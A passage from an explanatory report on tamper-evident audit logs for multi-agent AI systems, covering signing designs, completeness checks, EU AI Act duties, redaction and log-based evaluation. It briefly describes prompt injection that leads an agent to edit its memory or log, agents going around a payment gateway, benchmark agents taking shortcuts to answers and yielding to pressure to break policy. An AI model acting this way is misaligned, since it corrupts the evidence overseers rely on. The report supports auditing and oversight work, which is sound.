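*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on an attacker who takes control of the agent. Its design keeps the agent's signing key in a separate component called a kernel, which can run on the same machine or as a remote service. Each log entry contains the hash of the previous entry and a signature from the kernel. A central registry certifies the agent's identity, so a bank could check an entry from an airline's agent without prior contact with the airline.

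An attacker who misleads the agent, for example with instructions hidden in a web page, can't take the key or forge earlier entries. Zou and colleagues conclude that a valid signature shows that the named agent performed the recorded action. This follows only if the kernel observes the action or otherwise checks it. If the kernel signs any description the agent submits, an attacker could get a valid signature for a payment that never happened.

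InterSAGE is a proposal, and Zou and colleagues leave performance measurements and simulated attacks to later work. An outsider has to trust different parties in each of the three designs:

| Design | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Nobody has changed the entries since publication | The recorder when it wrote the entries, and the blockchain |
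| VET with a notary | A response came from the named service | The notary and the service |
| VET with an enclave | A response came from the named service | The hardware maker, the enclave and the service |
| InterSAGE | The agent's kernel signed the entries | The kernel and the registry |

Hardware attestation could reduce the trust an outsider has to place in the operator. A secure enclave signs a statement identifying the program running inside it, and the outsider compares that statement with a published version of the program. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attestation for the gateway that handles tool calls. An auditor could then check that the airline was running a gateway that logs every call.

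They haven't built this, and they warn that someone could still steal the attestation key or exploit a channel outside the enclave. The airline could also pay refunds without going through the gateway. The extra computing time may be modest, at least for a notary. When Grigor and colleagues moved their notary into an enclave, the time for 32 messages rose about 12%, from 136 to 152 seconds.

### Events that never reached the log

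If e8 never reaches the recorder, the other eight entries can still form a valid signed chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals and note that the log alone can't show whether someone suppressed an event within a batch. Several simple additions make accidental gaps easier to find and deliberate gaps harder to hide.

The component that produces an event should give it a sequence number before sending it to the recorder. If the log then contains events 1 to 7 and 9, event 8 is missing. If the recorder instead assigns the numbers on arrival, it will number the remaining eight events from 1 to 8 and leave no gap. Each component should have its own sequence so that an auditor can tell where the loss occurred.

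**Start and end markers.** Sequence numbers can't reveal a loss at the end, since a log cut off after event 7 looks the same as a complete log of seven events. An end marker should therefore give the total number of events. If a log has a start marker but no end marker, the run crashed or is still going, or the log lost its last entries. The phase markers that Nian and colleagues suggest can reveal the same problem within a run. To find runs that are missing altogether, the auditor needs an outside list, such as the airline's customer requests.

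A heartbeat is a regular entry that shows the recorder is working. Suppose the recorder writes one every minute, and the log contains no payments between 14:00 and 15:00. If the log has 60 heartbeats for that hour, there were probably no payments. If it has only 22, the recorder wrote nothing for about 38 minutes, and the auditor should check the bank statement for that period. Publishing hashes regularly can serve the same purpose if someone outside the airline watches for delays.

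**Declared sampling and known gaps.** If the airline keeps only some traces, the log should record the sampling rule and the number of runs before and after sampling. Suppose the airline randomly keeps 10% of 4,000 runs that involve no payment. It should have about 400, with a standard deviation of √(4,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 19. If only 310 remain, chance is very unlikely to be the reason. The log should also record known gaps within a run. For example, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a flag for when the server that runs the model doesn't reveal the state of its cache.

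An operator that controls all of these entries can falsify them together. To detect that, an auditor needs records from someone else.

### A worked reconciliation

Suppose an auditor examines one day of refunds and has four records: the ensemble's own log, the gateway's log, network records of requests from the agents' servers to the payment company, and the payment company's statement. The auditor uses call identifiers and receipt numbers to match individual refunds across them.

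| Ensemble log | Gateway | Network | Statement | Refunds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 409 | Normal payment |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 | The ensemble's logging failed |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | An agent went around the gateway |
| No | No | No | Yes | 1 | The payment started on another system |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | The payment failed or will appear the next day |
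| **411** | **415** | **417** | **416** | **418** | Total |

The ensemble's log has 411 refunds and the statement has 416. Seven refunds on the statement are missing from the log, but the totals differ by only five because the log also has two refunds that aren't on the statement. The auditor therefore has to match individual refunds instead of comparing totals.

The explanations are only starting points. A software fault might explain the four refunds missing from the ensemble's log, or someone might have deleted the entries. The auditor should also check whether the records are independent. If the same program writes the ensemble's log and the gateway's log, one fault could remove a refund from both.

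An auditor can use bills for model use to detect unlogged activity that didn't result in a payment. Suppose the log accounts for 8.2 million tokens, but the model provider charges for 9.0 million. The difference might come from retries, a different way of counting cached tokens, or calls that the airline chose not to log, including the nine unwanted responses in the earlier example of selective disclosure. InterSAGE includes signed records of token use for each agent and session, which would help the auditor narrow down the source.

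Reconciliation works best for events that someone else's system also records. The payment at e8 appears on a statement, but no outside company records the losing proposals at e7. The memory store might keep its own record of the search at e2, but the airline controls that too. For these internal events, an auditor has to rely more on sequence numbers, phase markers and early publication of hashes.

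### Separating the agents from their log

Agents' actions should generate log entries, but agents should not be able to write to the log directly, edit it or delete from it. Otherwise, the same fault that leads to a wrong payment could corrupt the evidence of it. An agent could damage the log without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting it to clear disk space, replacing it with a summary or following a malicious instruction in a document.

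Nian and colleagues scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw and found an add-on containing an instruction for the agent to modify `MEMORY.md`, a file that influences its later behaviour. If the log were an ordinary file that the agent could edit, a similar instruction could lead the agent to change the log too.

The airline should therefore have a separate program write the log under its own account, and keep the signing key and stored entries where the agents can't access them. The staff who manage the ensemble may also have reasons to change the log, so they shouldn't be the only people who control it.

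## Giving outsiders access: legal duties, retention and redaction

An airline can protect its log well and still refuse to show it to anyone. Whether it may refuse depends mainly on its contracts and the law. In the European Union, the main law on such logs is the AI Act, whose logging rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

The invented refund ensemble probably isn't high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of high-risk fields. Airline refunds don't obviously belong to any of these, but an ensemble with the same design that decided on applications for public benefits would probably be high-risk.

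### Events without a format

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially;
- monitoring the system once it is on the market, which is the job of the provider (the organisation that develops it or has it developed);
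- monitoring its operation, which is the job of the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

Article 12 doesn't specify a log format, and it sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't explicitly require logs to identify who checked or approved anything.

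The article doesn't mention workspace updates, memory searches or candidate selections either, so it covers them only if they are relevant to one of the three purposes. Suppose a benefits ensemble rejects an applicant because of a note from someone else's case, the equivalent of m17. A log without memory searches could hardly help anyone identify that risk, so there is a good argument that the article covers those searches. The argument is weaker for losing candidates, which a provider could plausibly leave out.

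*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a broad reading of Article 12, under which the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The paper's account of what an investigator needs is reasonable, but the wording of Article 12 leaves providers a lot of room to disagree.

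No provider has to comply yet, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported these amendments in force in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

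### Six months may be too short

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Baig and Kazmi, *Article 19*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers and requires a period that suits the system's purpose (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change these periods. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

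Memory makes a uniform period of six months risky. Suppose the airline deletes every log after exactly six months, and the relevant dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The run for case C-118 ends, having written m17 to memory |
| 20 June | The refund run retrieves m17 and pays 180 euros |
| 10 July | The airline deletes the log of C-118 |
| 1 August | An auditor asks who wrote m17 |

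The auditor can still read the log of the refund run, which the airline keeps until 20 December. But the entry that created m17 is gone, even though m17 may still be in memory and influencing new runs. To prevent this, the airline should keep that entry until at least six months after the last run that retrieved m17. It doesn't have to keep the rest of the January log, so it can limit the personal data it stores.

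Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. When several companies hold parts of a trace, their contracts should specify who keeps which part and for how long.

### Who can demand the log

The Act gives rights of access mainly to public authorities. *Article 21* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) contains the only one that deals directly with logs. *Article 74* (European Commission) covers documentation, data and source code, and *Article 91* (European Commission) deals with providers of general-purpose models.

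| Who asks | What they can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A competent authority, from a provider | Automatically generated logs and evidence that the system conforms to the rules | A reasoned request; the logs must be under the provider's control |
| A market surveillance authority, from a provider | Documentation and the data used for training, validation and testing | Relevant to the authority's tasks and limited to what they require |
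| A market surveillance authority | Source code | Necessary to assess conformity, and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
| The European Commission, from the provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation and any other information necessary to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |

An authority can therefore obtain logs more easily than source code, which is another reason to record the selection rule at e7 in the log. If the rule exists only in the scaffold's code, the authority may have to try other methods before it can read the rule.

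Article 21 applies to providers, so it doesn't cover logs that only the deployer holds. For those, an authority would have to rely on its other powers or on the deployer's general duty to cooperate. Deployers must also report serious incidents, first to the provider and then to any importer or distributor and the authorities.

The Omnibus may change which authority to approach. Orrick reports that it gives a larger enforcement role to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the proposal as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described it in March, the office would supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms and systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. An airline that built an ensemble on another company's model would then normally deal with a national authority.

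None of these provisions entitles an independent evaluator or an affected customer to read the log. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The authority could then request the log. EU data protection law also lets people request a copy of their own personal data, but this wouldn't normally entitle the customer who received the refund to the notes on someone else's case.

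### Standards still in draft

Technical standards may eventually specify what Article 12 leaves open. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Organisations should use it together with a risk management system, according to the draft. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect this technical work to the Act.

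Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international committee writes the technical specification and the European one maps it to the Act's requirements. Once the EU has accepted such a standard, a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the company meets the corresponding legal requirements unless there is evidence otherwise.

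Neither standard was final in June 2026. The international one had reached its last draft stage, and the European one had just gone out for comment. The catalogue entries for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) and *prEN 18229-1* give publication dates of 14 June and 30 May 2027, respectively. If both are published on time, companies will have about six months before the first high-risk rules apply. An airline that designs its log now should expect to add or rename fields later.

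### Incident reports in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The report contains the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. The law doesn't require developers to keep a log, although they would struggle to establish what happened without one. The refund wouldn't qualify, because the law covers severe harms and the airline doesn't develop frontier models.

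The Act also lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, for example to protect trade secrets. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### How much sensitive data a log may contain

Internal messages are valuable evidence, but they often contain more personal data than the task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives the example of a medical scheduling agent that sent a patient a harmless confirmation but included the patient's entire medical record in a message to another agent.

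To measure how often this happens, they wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a set of private fields and a list of the ones the task requires. They ran the scenarios with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced 4,979 valid traces. They counted a leak whenever a private field the task didn't require appeared in a place they were monitoring. To find leaks, they searched for planted markers and known fields, and had a language model look for less obvious cases.

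| Where the private data appeared | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of several agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| At least one of the three places in a multi-agent system | 68.9% |

El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that checking final outputs misses 41.7% of violations. That figure appears to be 68.9% minus 27.2%, which is a share of all traces. As a share of the traces with a leak, it is 41.7/68.9, or about 61%, so the problem is larger than their wording suggests.

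Here, "leak" means unnecessary sharing of private data, and most of these messages never left the system. Such sharing increases the damage if someone later gains access. The five models are fairly old, and newer ones may share less. The results still matter for logging because a log that copies every message also copies the private data in it. The researchers built a way to monitor logs but didn't measure them at scale. If the airline's agents behaved like those in the benchmark, about two thirds of its full logs would contain private data that the task didn't need.

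Common privacy filters wouldn't solve this, because those that El Yagoubi and colleagues reviewed check only what reaches the user, not internal messages or memory. Recorded reasoning adds to the exposure. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite research by Green and colleagues in which reasoning models often included private data in their reasoning even when the final answer was safe.

Personal data is only one reason to restrict access. Prompts and selection rules may be trade secrets, and some details help attackers. If the airline published the rule that a supportive note adds 0.10 to a proposal's score, a dishonest customer would know what kind of text to plant. Logs of benchmark runs can also contain the tasks and their solutions, which later models may be trained on or find online.

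### What redaction does to the refund evidence

The simplest remedy is to omit each entry's contents and keep only its type, time and actor. Masking replaces sensitive values with a general label, such as "CUSTOMER". With consistent pseudonyms, the airline replaces each customer or case number with an invented one and uses the same replacement wherever that number appears.

These methods have very different effects on the evidence that m17 came from another customer's case:

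| Version of the log | Customer at e1 | Owner of m17 at e2 | What an auditor would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 77 | The item belongs to someone else |
| Identifiers deleted | Missing | Missing | Nobody can tell |
| Identifiers masked | CUSTOMER | CUSTOMER | The item might seem to belong to the same customer |
| New pseudonym at every event | K4 | R9 | Nobody can tell, because one customer would also have two names |
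| Consistent pseudonyms | K4 | R9 | The item belongs to someone else |

Masking can be worse than deletion because two different values replaced by the same label look like a match. The case numbers need the same treatment as the customer numbers, because if the airline deletes C-118 and C-204, the auditor loses the evidence that m17 came from another case.

The loss can also be measured as the share of rules that an auditor can check from the log. Suppose the original log contains an approval field, so an auditor can check all four rules introduced earlier: approval of large refunds, payment of no more than the customer requested, no memory items from other customers, and no more than 30 events.

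| Redaction | Rules the auditor can still check | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent pseudonyms | All four | 1 |
| Customer and case numbers deleted | Approval, amount and event limit | 0.75 |
| Amounts replaced with "above 100 euros" | Approval, memory and event limit | 0.75 |
| Amounts deleted | Memory and event limit | 0.5 |
| All contents omitted | Event limit | 0.25 |

The auditor can still check approval here without customer numbers, but only because the approval field contains "none". If the field referred to an approval, the auditor would need those numbers too.

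The airline can create pseudonyms by combining each customer number with a secret key and hashing the result. It shouldn't shorten them too much, because two customers could then share a pseudonym and the auditor would mistake them for one person. With four hexadecimal characters, there are 65,536 possible pseudonyms, and the chance that at least two of 400 customers share one is about 70%. With sixteen characters, the chance is negligible.

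Consistent pseudonyms also make people easier to recognise. Someone who knows that a friend received 180 euros on a particular day could find the friend's pseudonym and follow it through every other run. To reduce this risk, the airline can give each recipient of the log a different set of pseudonyms and round the times.

Names in free text are harder to replace than numbers in fixed fields. Suppose a program has a 98% chance of finding each name, independently of the others. It then has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of missing at least one name in a log that contains ten. The airline shouldn't publish such logs without further checks.

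### Redaction that preserves the hashes

Redaction normally breaks the protection against tampering. If the airline hashes e8 as a single piece of text and later removes the customer number, the entry no longer matches its hash, and the auditor can't tell an honest redaction from a falsified amount.

The airline can avoid this by hashing each field separately when it writes the entry:

1. For each field i, the recorder generates a random value sᵢ, called a salt, and calculates cᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ valueᵢ), in the same notation as for the hash chain.
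2. It calculates the hash of the whole entry from the results, H(c₁ ‖ c₂ ‖ … ‖ cₙ), and adds this to the hash chain.
3. To hide the customer number, the airline withholds that field's value and salt but discloses its cᵢ.
4. The auditor recalculates the hashes of the visible fields, adds the hidden field's cᵢ and checks the entry against the chain.

The auditor can then confirm that the amount of 180 euros and the "none" in the approval field are original without learning who the customer is. The salt is necessary because an eight-digit customer number has only 100 million possible values, and without a salt a computer could hash them all in minutes and find the match. The method also helps with erasure, because the remaining log still passes the check if the airline later deletes the customer number and its salt.

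Random salts hide whether two fields have the same value, so the auditor can't use the hashes to compare the customer at e1 with the owner of m17. The recorder could write a consistent pseudonym as an extra field from the start, which the chain would protect. But all recipients would see the same pseudonyms and could use them to combine what they know.

The airline could instead add separate pseudonyms for each recipient later and let the auditor compare a random sample of them with the originals. If 5% of the pseudonyms were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no errors about 8% of the time.

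### Access without a copy

Some evidence is too sensitive to release even after redaction. An auditor can instead examine the full log in a secure reading room, which can be a locked-down computer, and take away only approved notes. The log keeps the link to m17 and all the free text. However, nobody else can easily check the auditor's conclusions, and the airline may be able to watch what the auditor looks at.

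Alternatively, the auditor can send the airline a query to run, such as "How many refunds above 100 euros had no approval?" The airline returns only the number. The auditor has to trust that the airline ran the query correctly on the whole log. To check this, the auditor can submit several test requests for refunds in advance, without telling the staff who run the query, and see whether the results include them.

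Numbers can reveal personal data too. If the count of unapproved refunds is 12 for all customers and 11 for all except customer 31, then customer 31 received one. The airline could refuse queries about small groups, but neither of these queries concerns a small group, so it also has to compare each new query with earlier ones.

The methods suit different outsiders. A regulator investigating one payment needs the full entries, perhaps in a reading room. An evaluator measuring how often unapproved payments occur can do much of the work with counts and pseudonymised logs.

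### Releasing evaluation logs by default

Test logs raise different issues from logs about real customers. Kirgis and colleagues argue that developers who publish benchmark results ask the public to trust them without evidence. They want releasing logs to become the default for new models, benchmarks and large leaderboards, with restricted access where appropriate.

Their strongest evidence comes from reading such logs themselves. In an airline customer-service benchmark, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. An outsider with only the scores would probably have blamed the agents for many of the resulting failures.

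They expect operators to object on grounds of contamination, trade secrets and privacy. Their examples support the contamination objection. Agents in cybersecurity tests have found answers in online blogs, and web-browsing agents have gone to the benchmark's own dataset. A published log with worked solutions would give agents another source of answers.

Kirgis and colleagues respond that anonymisation and restricted access can address all three concerns, but they don't test this. Their argument is most convincing for privacy, because the customers in many benchmarks are invented. Restricted access can also limit contamination if evaluators keep the logs offline, and the benchmark's creators could publish everything once they retire the tasks. Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because evaluators may be unable to explain a failure if a prompt or selection rule has been removed from the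 logs.

It is therefore reasonable to release evaluation logs by default and require the operator to justify each exception. For logs of real customers, it would be better to restrict access by default and give auditors enough to check specific rules. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise call for secure access for independent third parties, especially in tests of whether a model hides dangerous abilities.

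### What evaluators have received

In practice, access to logs ranges from public downloads to confidential agreements. Kirgis and colleagues report that the leaderboards of SWE-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, three tests for agents that write code or use a computer's command line, have begun to release logs alongside scores. Evaluators who run a test themselves already have most of the log but may still depend on the developer for the model's hidden reasoning.

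The evaluation organisation METR received some of that material for its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning traces and answered questions about how it had developed the model. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

Under these terms, METR obtained evidence that it couldn't have gathered by running the model as an ordinary customer. But a right of approval lets a developer remove an unwelcome finding, and readers may not learn that it did. An evaluator could accept a narrower right to remove only trade secrets, personal data and dangerous details. The evaluator should also be free to state what kind of material the developer removed or refused to provide, much as California requires developers to do when they redact their own safety documents.

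## Evaluating an ensemble from its logs

An evaluator who obtains the airline's logs still has to turn thousands of entries into findings that other people can check. Suppose two evaluators receive the same refund logs. One judges whether the agents behaved well, and the other counts the refunds above 100 euros that lacked an approval. A third person could reproduce the count but probably not the judgment. Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that a claim based on logs needs supporting evidence, a standard for comparison and a check on the method. Kirgis and colleagues propose a four-step procedure that covers all three.

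### From a question to a finding

The evaluator first chooses a claim to test, such as that a benchmark score reflects real ability, that the ability will carry over to everyday use, or that the ensemble acts safely. This choice determines how much evidence the evaluator needs. If the claim is that agents never delete a database, one confirmed deletion refutes it, and a person can check every suspected case. False alarms then do little harm, so the search should be broad. A claim that one behaviour makes another more likely is harder to test, because missed cases and false alarms can both distort the result.

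Next, the evaluator checks that the logs contain the records the claim requires. Kirgis and colleagues describe missing context as the most common obstacle. An evaluator needs the full instructions an agent received to tell whether it cheated, and the result of each run to tell whether a behaviour is associated with failure. If a model graded the runs, the logs should also include the grader's input, instructions and decision, since a model may grade the same work differently a second time.

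The evaluator then labels the runs using a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a log shows a certain behaviour. A rubric usually starts as a broad question and gets narrower as the evaluator reads examples. "Did the ensemble misuse its memory?" might become "Did a note from another customer's case enter the workspace, and did the run lack an approval of its own?" A model can apply the final rubric to thousands of logs. People should label some of the same logs, preferably ones that were not used to write the rubric, so the evaluator can report how often the model is right.

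In their study of company agents, Ma and colleagues require each finding to cite specific log entries. A program confirms that those entries exist, and a separate assessment determines whether they establish the violation. If they don't, the finding remains only a lead. A case without enough evidence counts as unassessed.

In the last step, the evaluator relates the labels to outcomes. Suppose the airline's logs contain 2,000 requests for more than 100 euros:

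| Runs | Number | Payments without approval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer's note in the workspace | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| No such note | 1,900 | 38 | 2% |

The risk ratio is 12/2 = 6, so unapproved payments were six times as common in runs with a stray note. But only 12 of the 50 unapproved payments involved such a note. Even if the notes caused all 12, keeping stray notes out of the workspace would leave 38 unapproved payments.

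The ratio also doesn't establish that the notes caused anything, because customers who mention a supervisor might prompt both a search for old approvals and a quicker payment. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical models that adjust for differences between tasks and models, and they advise against causal claims without an experiment. Repeated runs also matter, because Wiedmann and colleagues found that scores varied a lot even when nothing about the agent had changed.

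For more detailed instructions, Kirgis and colleagues refer readers to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois et al., 2026).

### An airline benchmark with 25 faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tried their procedure on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow a written policy. The usual score, pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times out of five. For a task with n attempts and c successes, the estimate is C(c, 5)/C(n, 5), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark averages these estimates over all tasks. An agent with eight successes in ten attempts at a task gets 56/252, or about 0.22, for that task, so occasional failures lower the score sharply.

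The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all with the same simple scaffold. The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and on which the more capable agents did relatively badly, since a good agent may fail a faulty task because it follows the policy. They used these patterns to write a rubric, which two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied to failed runs. The researchers also checked each task by hand.

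They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy prohibited. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. For example, one tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks from the set of 50 raised the average pass^5 score from 20.8% to 40.0%. All 50 tasks contributed 50 × 20.8% = 10.4 points and the 25 sound ones contributed 25 × 40.0% = 10.0, which leaves 0.4 points for the faulty tasks, an average of 1.6%. The original score was therefore close to the 20.0% that agents would have averaged if the faulty tasks had been impossible.

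The corrected score may still be too high because the rubric applied only to failed runs. It could identify tasks that wrongly failed an agent but not tasks that wrongly passed one. A full correction would also require checking the successful runs.

The logs also showed a difference between models that did not appear in their scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. A judge model counted how often the agent gave in and granted an inappropriate credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 score, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The comparison covers only 13 tasks, and both models are now old, but an airline choosing between two agents would want to know about such a difference.

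### Mistakes by model judges

Kirgis and colleagues compared the judges' results with their own manual list of 25 faulty tasks. They also compared that list with a separate manual review by Amazon researchers, which they found only after finishing their own.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also on the manual list | Share of flags that were correct | Share of the 25 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | 24 | 20 | 83% | 80% |
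| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 73% | 96% |

The models missed few faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Counting only the tasks that both models flagged wouldn't have solved this. They both flagged 29 tasks, and the manual list has only 25, so at least four of the shared flags were false alarms. The manual list is also open to dispute, because the two human teams disagreed on nine tasks.

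False flags would be a bigger problem in a search for rare events. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 9 of the 25 sound tasks, or 36%. Suppose a judge with the same error rates read 1,000 refund runs, ten of which contained a violation. It would find about 9.6 of the ten, but it would also flag 0.36 × 990, or about 356, of the compliant runs. Fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. The number of flags would greatly exaggerate the problem, but an evaluator could get a reasonable count by having people check every flag.

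The choice of judge can also create a conflict of interest. In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) evaluated five models from their logs and used one of the five as the only judge, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their ranking would be more convincing if a judge from outside the five had reproduced it.

### Objections to log analysis

Reading logs is one way to improve a benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues used logs to find faults in the airline benchmark, many of which a careful designer could have avoided. Those avoidable faults suggest that evaluators need better benchmarks more than they need log analysis, but the researchers argue that no designer can foresee every shortcut an agent will find, especially in long tasks.

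Another view is that only outcomes matter. An agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still shown some ability, and separate tests can cover costly or unsafe actions. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and an agent that succeeds through a shortcut may fail when the scaffold or environment changes.

The refund run supports their answer, since the customer got the money and the run looked like a success. A defender of outcome tests could add a valid approval to the definition of success, and for an exact rule like this one, that would be cheaper and more reliable than asking a model to read the logs. But this works only for problems that someone has anticipated, and the airline might never have thought to test for notes from other customers' cases.

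Critics can also object that judges make mistakes, so the judges themselves need to be evaluated. Long logs are expensive to analyse, and the same money could pay for more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that a judge needs to read each log only a few times. This is convincing for narrow questions, such as whether an approval came before a payment, but less so when the judge has to work out which of many steps caused a failure.

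### Finding the responsible agent and step

Researchers call this harder task "failure attribution". In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults in simulated office work so that they knew the correct answers. The system had to update a particular record in each run. In 216 of 312 runs, one of nine components picked a reference to the wrong record. The reference looked valid, and the error had no visible effect until a later step used the reference to find the record. The system then updated the wrong record, and a final check failed.

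Five models read the logs and tried to name the step where the fault began. With complete logs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were right 97.2% of the time, GPT-5.5 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max 33.8%. With logs reduced to fields such as event types, statuses and the links between events, the models still recognised almost every failed run but found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. About 98% or more of their answers named the update of the wrong record, which was where the damage appeared. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against this mistake, because blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause".

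Zhu and Pu call two of their reduced logs "OpenTelemetry-compatible" and "OpenInference-compatible", but both use the same small set of generic fields, so the result doesn't show that either format is unsuitable. A fuller OpenTelemetry log, with messages and an operator's own fields, could contain the missing decision. But an airline that recorded only the required fields could end up with a log much like the reduced ones.

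The researchers also removed one kind of information at a time. When they removed the content of decisions, meaning the reference each component chose, all five models scored zero. This was partly by design, because the planted faults came in pairs that began at different steps, and without the decisions, the two logs in each pair were identical. A reader could therefore be right about at most one of them. A missing field makes a rule undecidable for the same reason.

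Removing the information that connected each reference to a record cut accuracy to between 9% and 66%. But removing tool inputs and state changes left it at 81% or higher, and four of the five models did at least as well without them. Extra detail about later steps may have been a distraction. For the refund run, this suggests that the source of m17 and the selection at e7 are more useful than further detail about the payment.

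Zhu and Pu also tested whether models still give an answer when a log is insufficient. They gave the models identical logs from runs with different origins and told them not to name an origin unless the evidence supported one. When the logs were sparse, no model gave an unsupported answer. When they were detailed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named an origin every time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 12.5%. A detailed log that lacks the decisive field may therefore be more misleading than a sparse one.

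The researchers then told the models to rule out other explanations before answering. The rate of unsupported answers fell to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Opus 5, but stayed at 100% for the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 34.0% of cases where the evidence was sufficient, up from 24.3%.

Planted faults are easier to study than real ones, partly because they follow a pattern. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failures that arose naturally in two multi-agent systems and a coding agent. It includes each agent's full input as well as its output. The paper's best method for reading a log found the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the decisive step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

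Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative improvement for steps with the full logs, a gain of 13 percentage points. Inputs mattered so much because a list of outputs shows the order of events but not what information each agent had when it acted.

A figure of 30% is low but well above chance. *ReCast* (2026), which used 175 of these runs, gives an average of 25.1 possible steps per run, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time in a run of that length. Errors near the start were the hardest to find. In one system, Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle and 52% in the last third. Re-running parts of the failed task raised overall step accuracy to 33.3%.

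*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) annotated 170 failed runs and introduced a tool that generates constraints a run should meet, checks them step by step and gives a judge model the violations with their evidence. It reports a 75% relative improvement over earlier methods in locating the critical step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier benchmark, Who&When, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The study's best methods identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases and the step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than chance.

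Part of that poor result may come from the logs. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures from the dataset and judged that at least 21% had no reliable answer, because the logs contained the agents' outputs but not their inputs. The following table puts the results with fuller and poorer logs side by side:

| Study | Log | Correct agent or component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Pu, planted faults | Complete | 45.4% to 97.7% | 33.8% to 97.2% |
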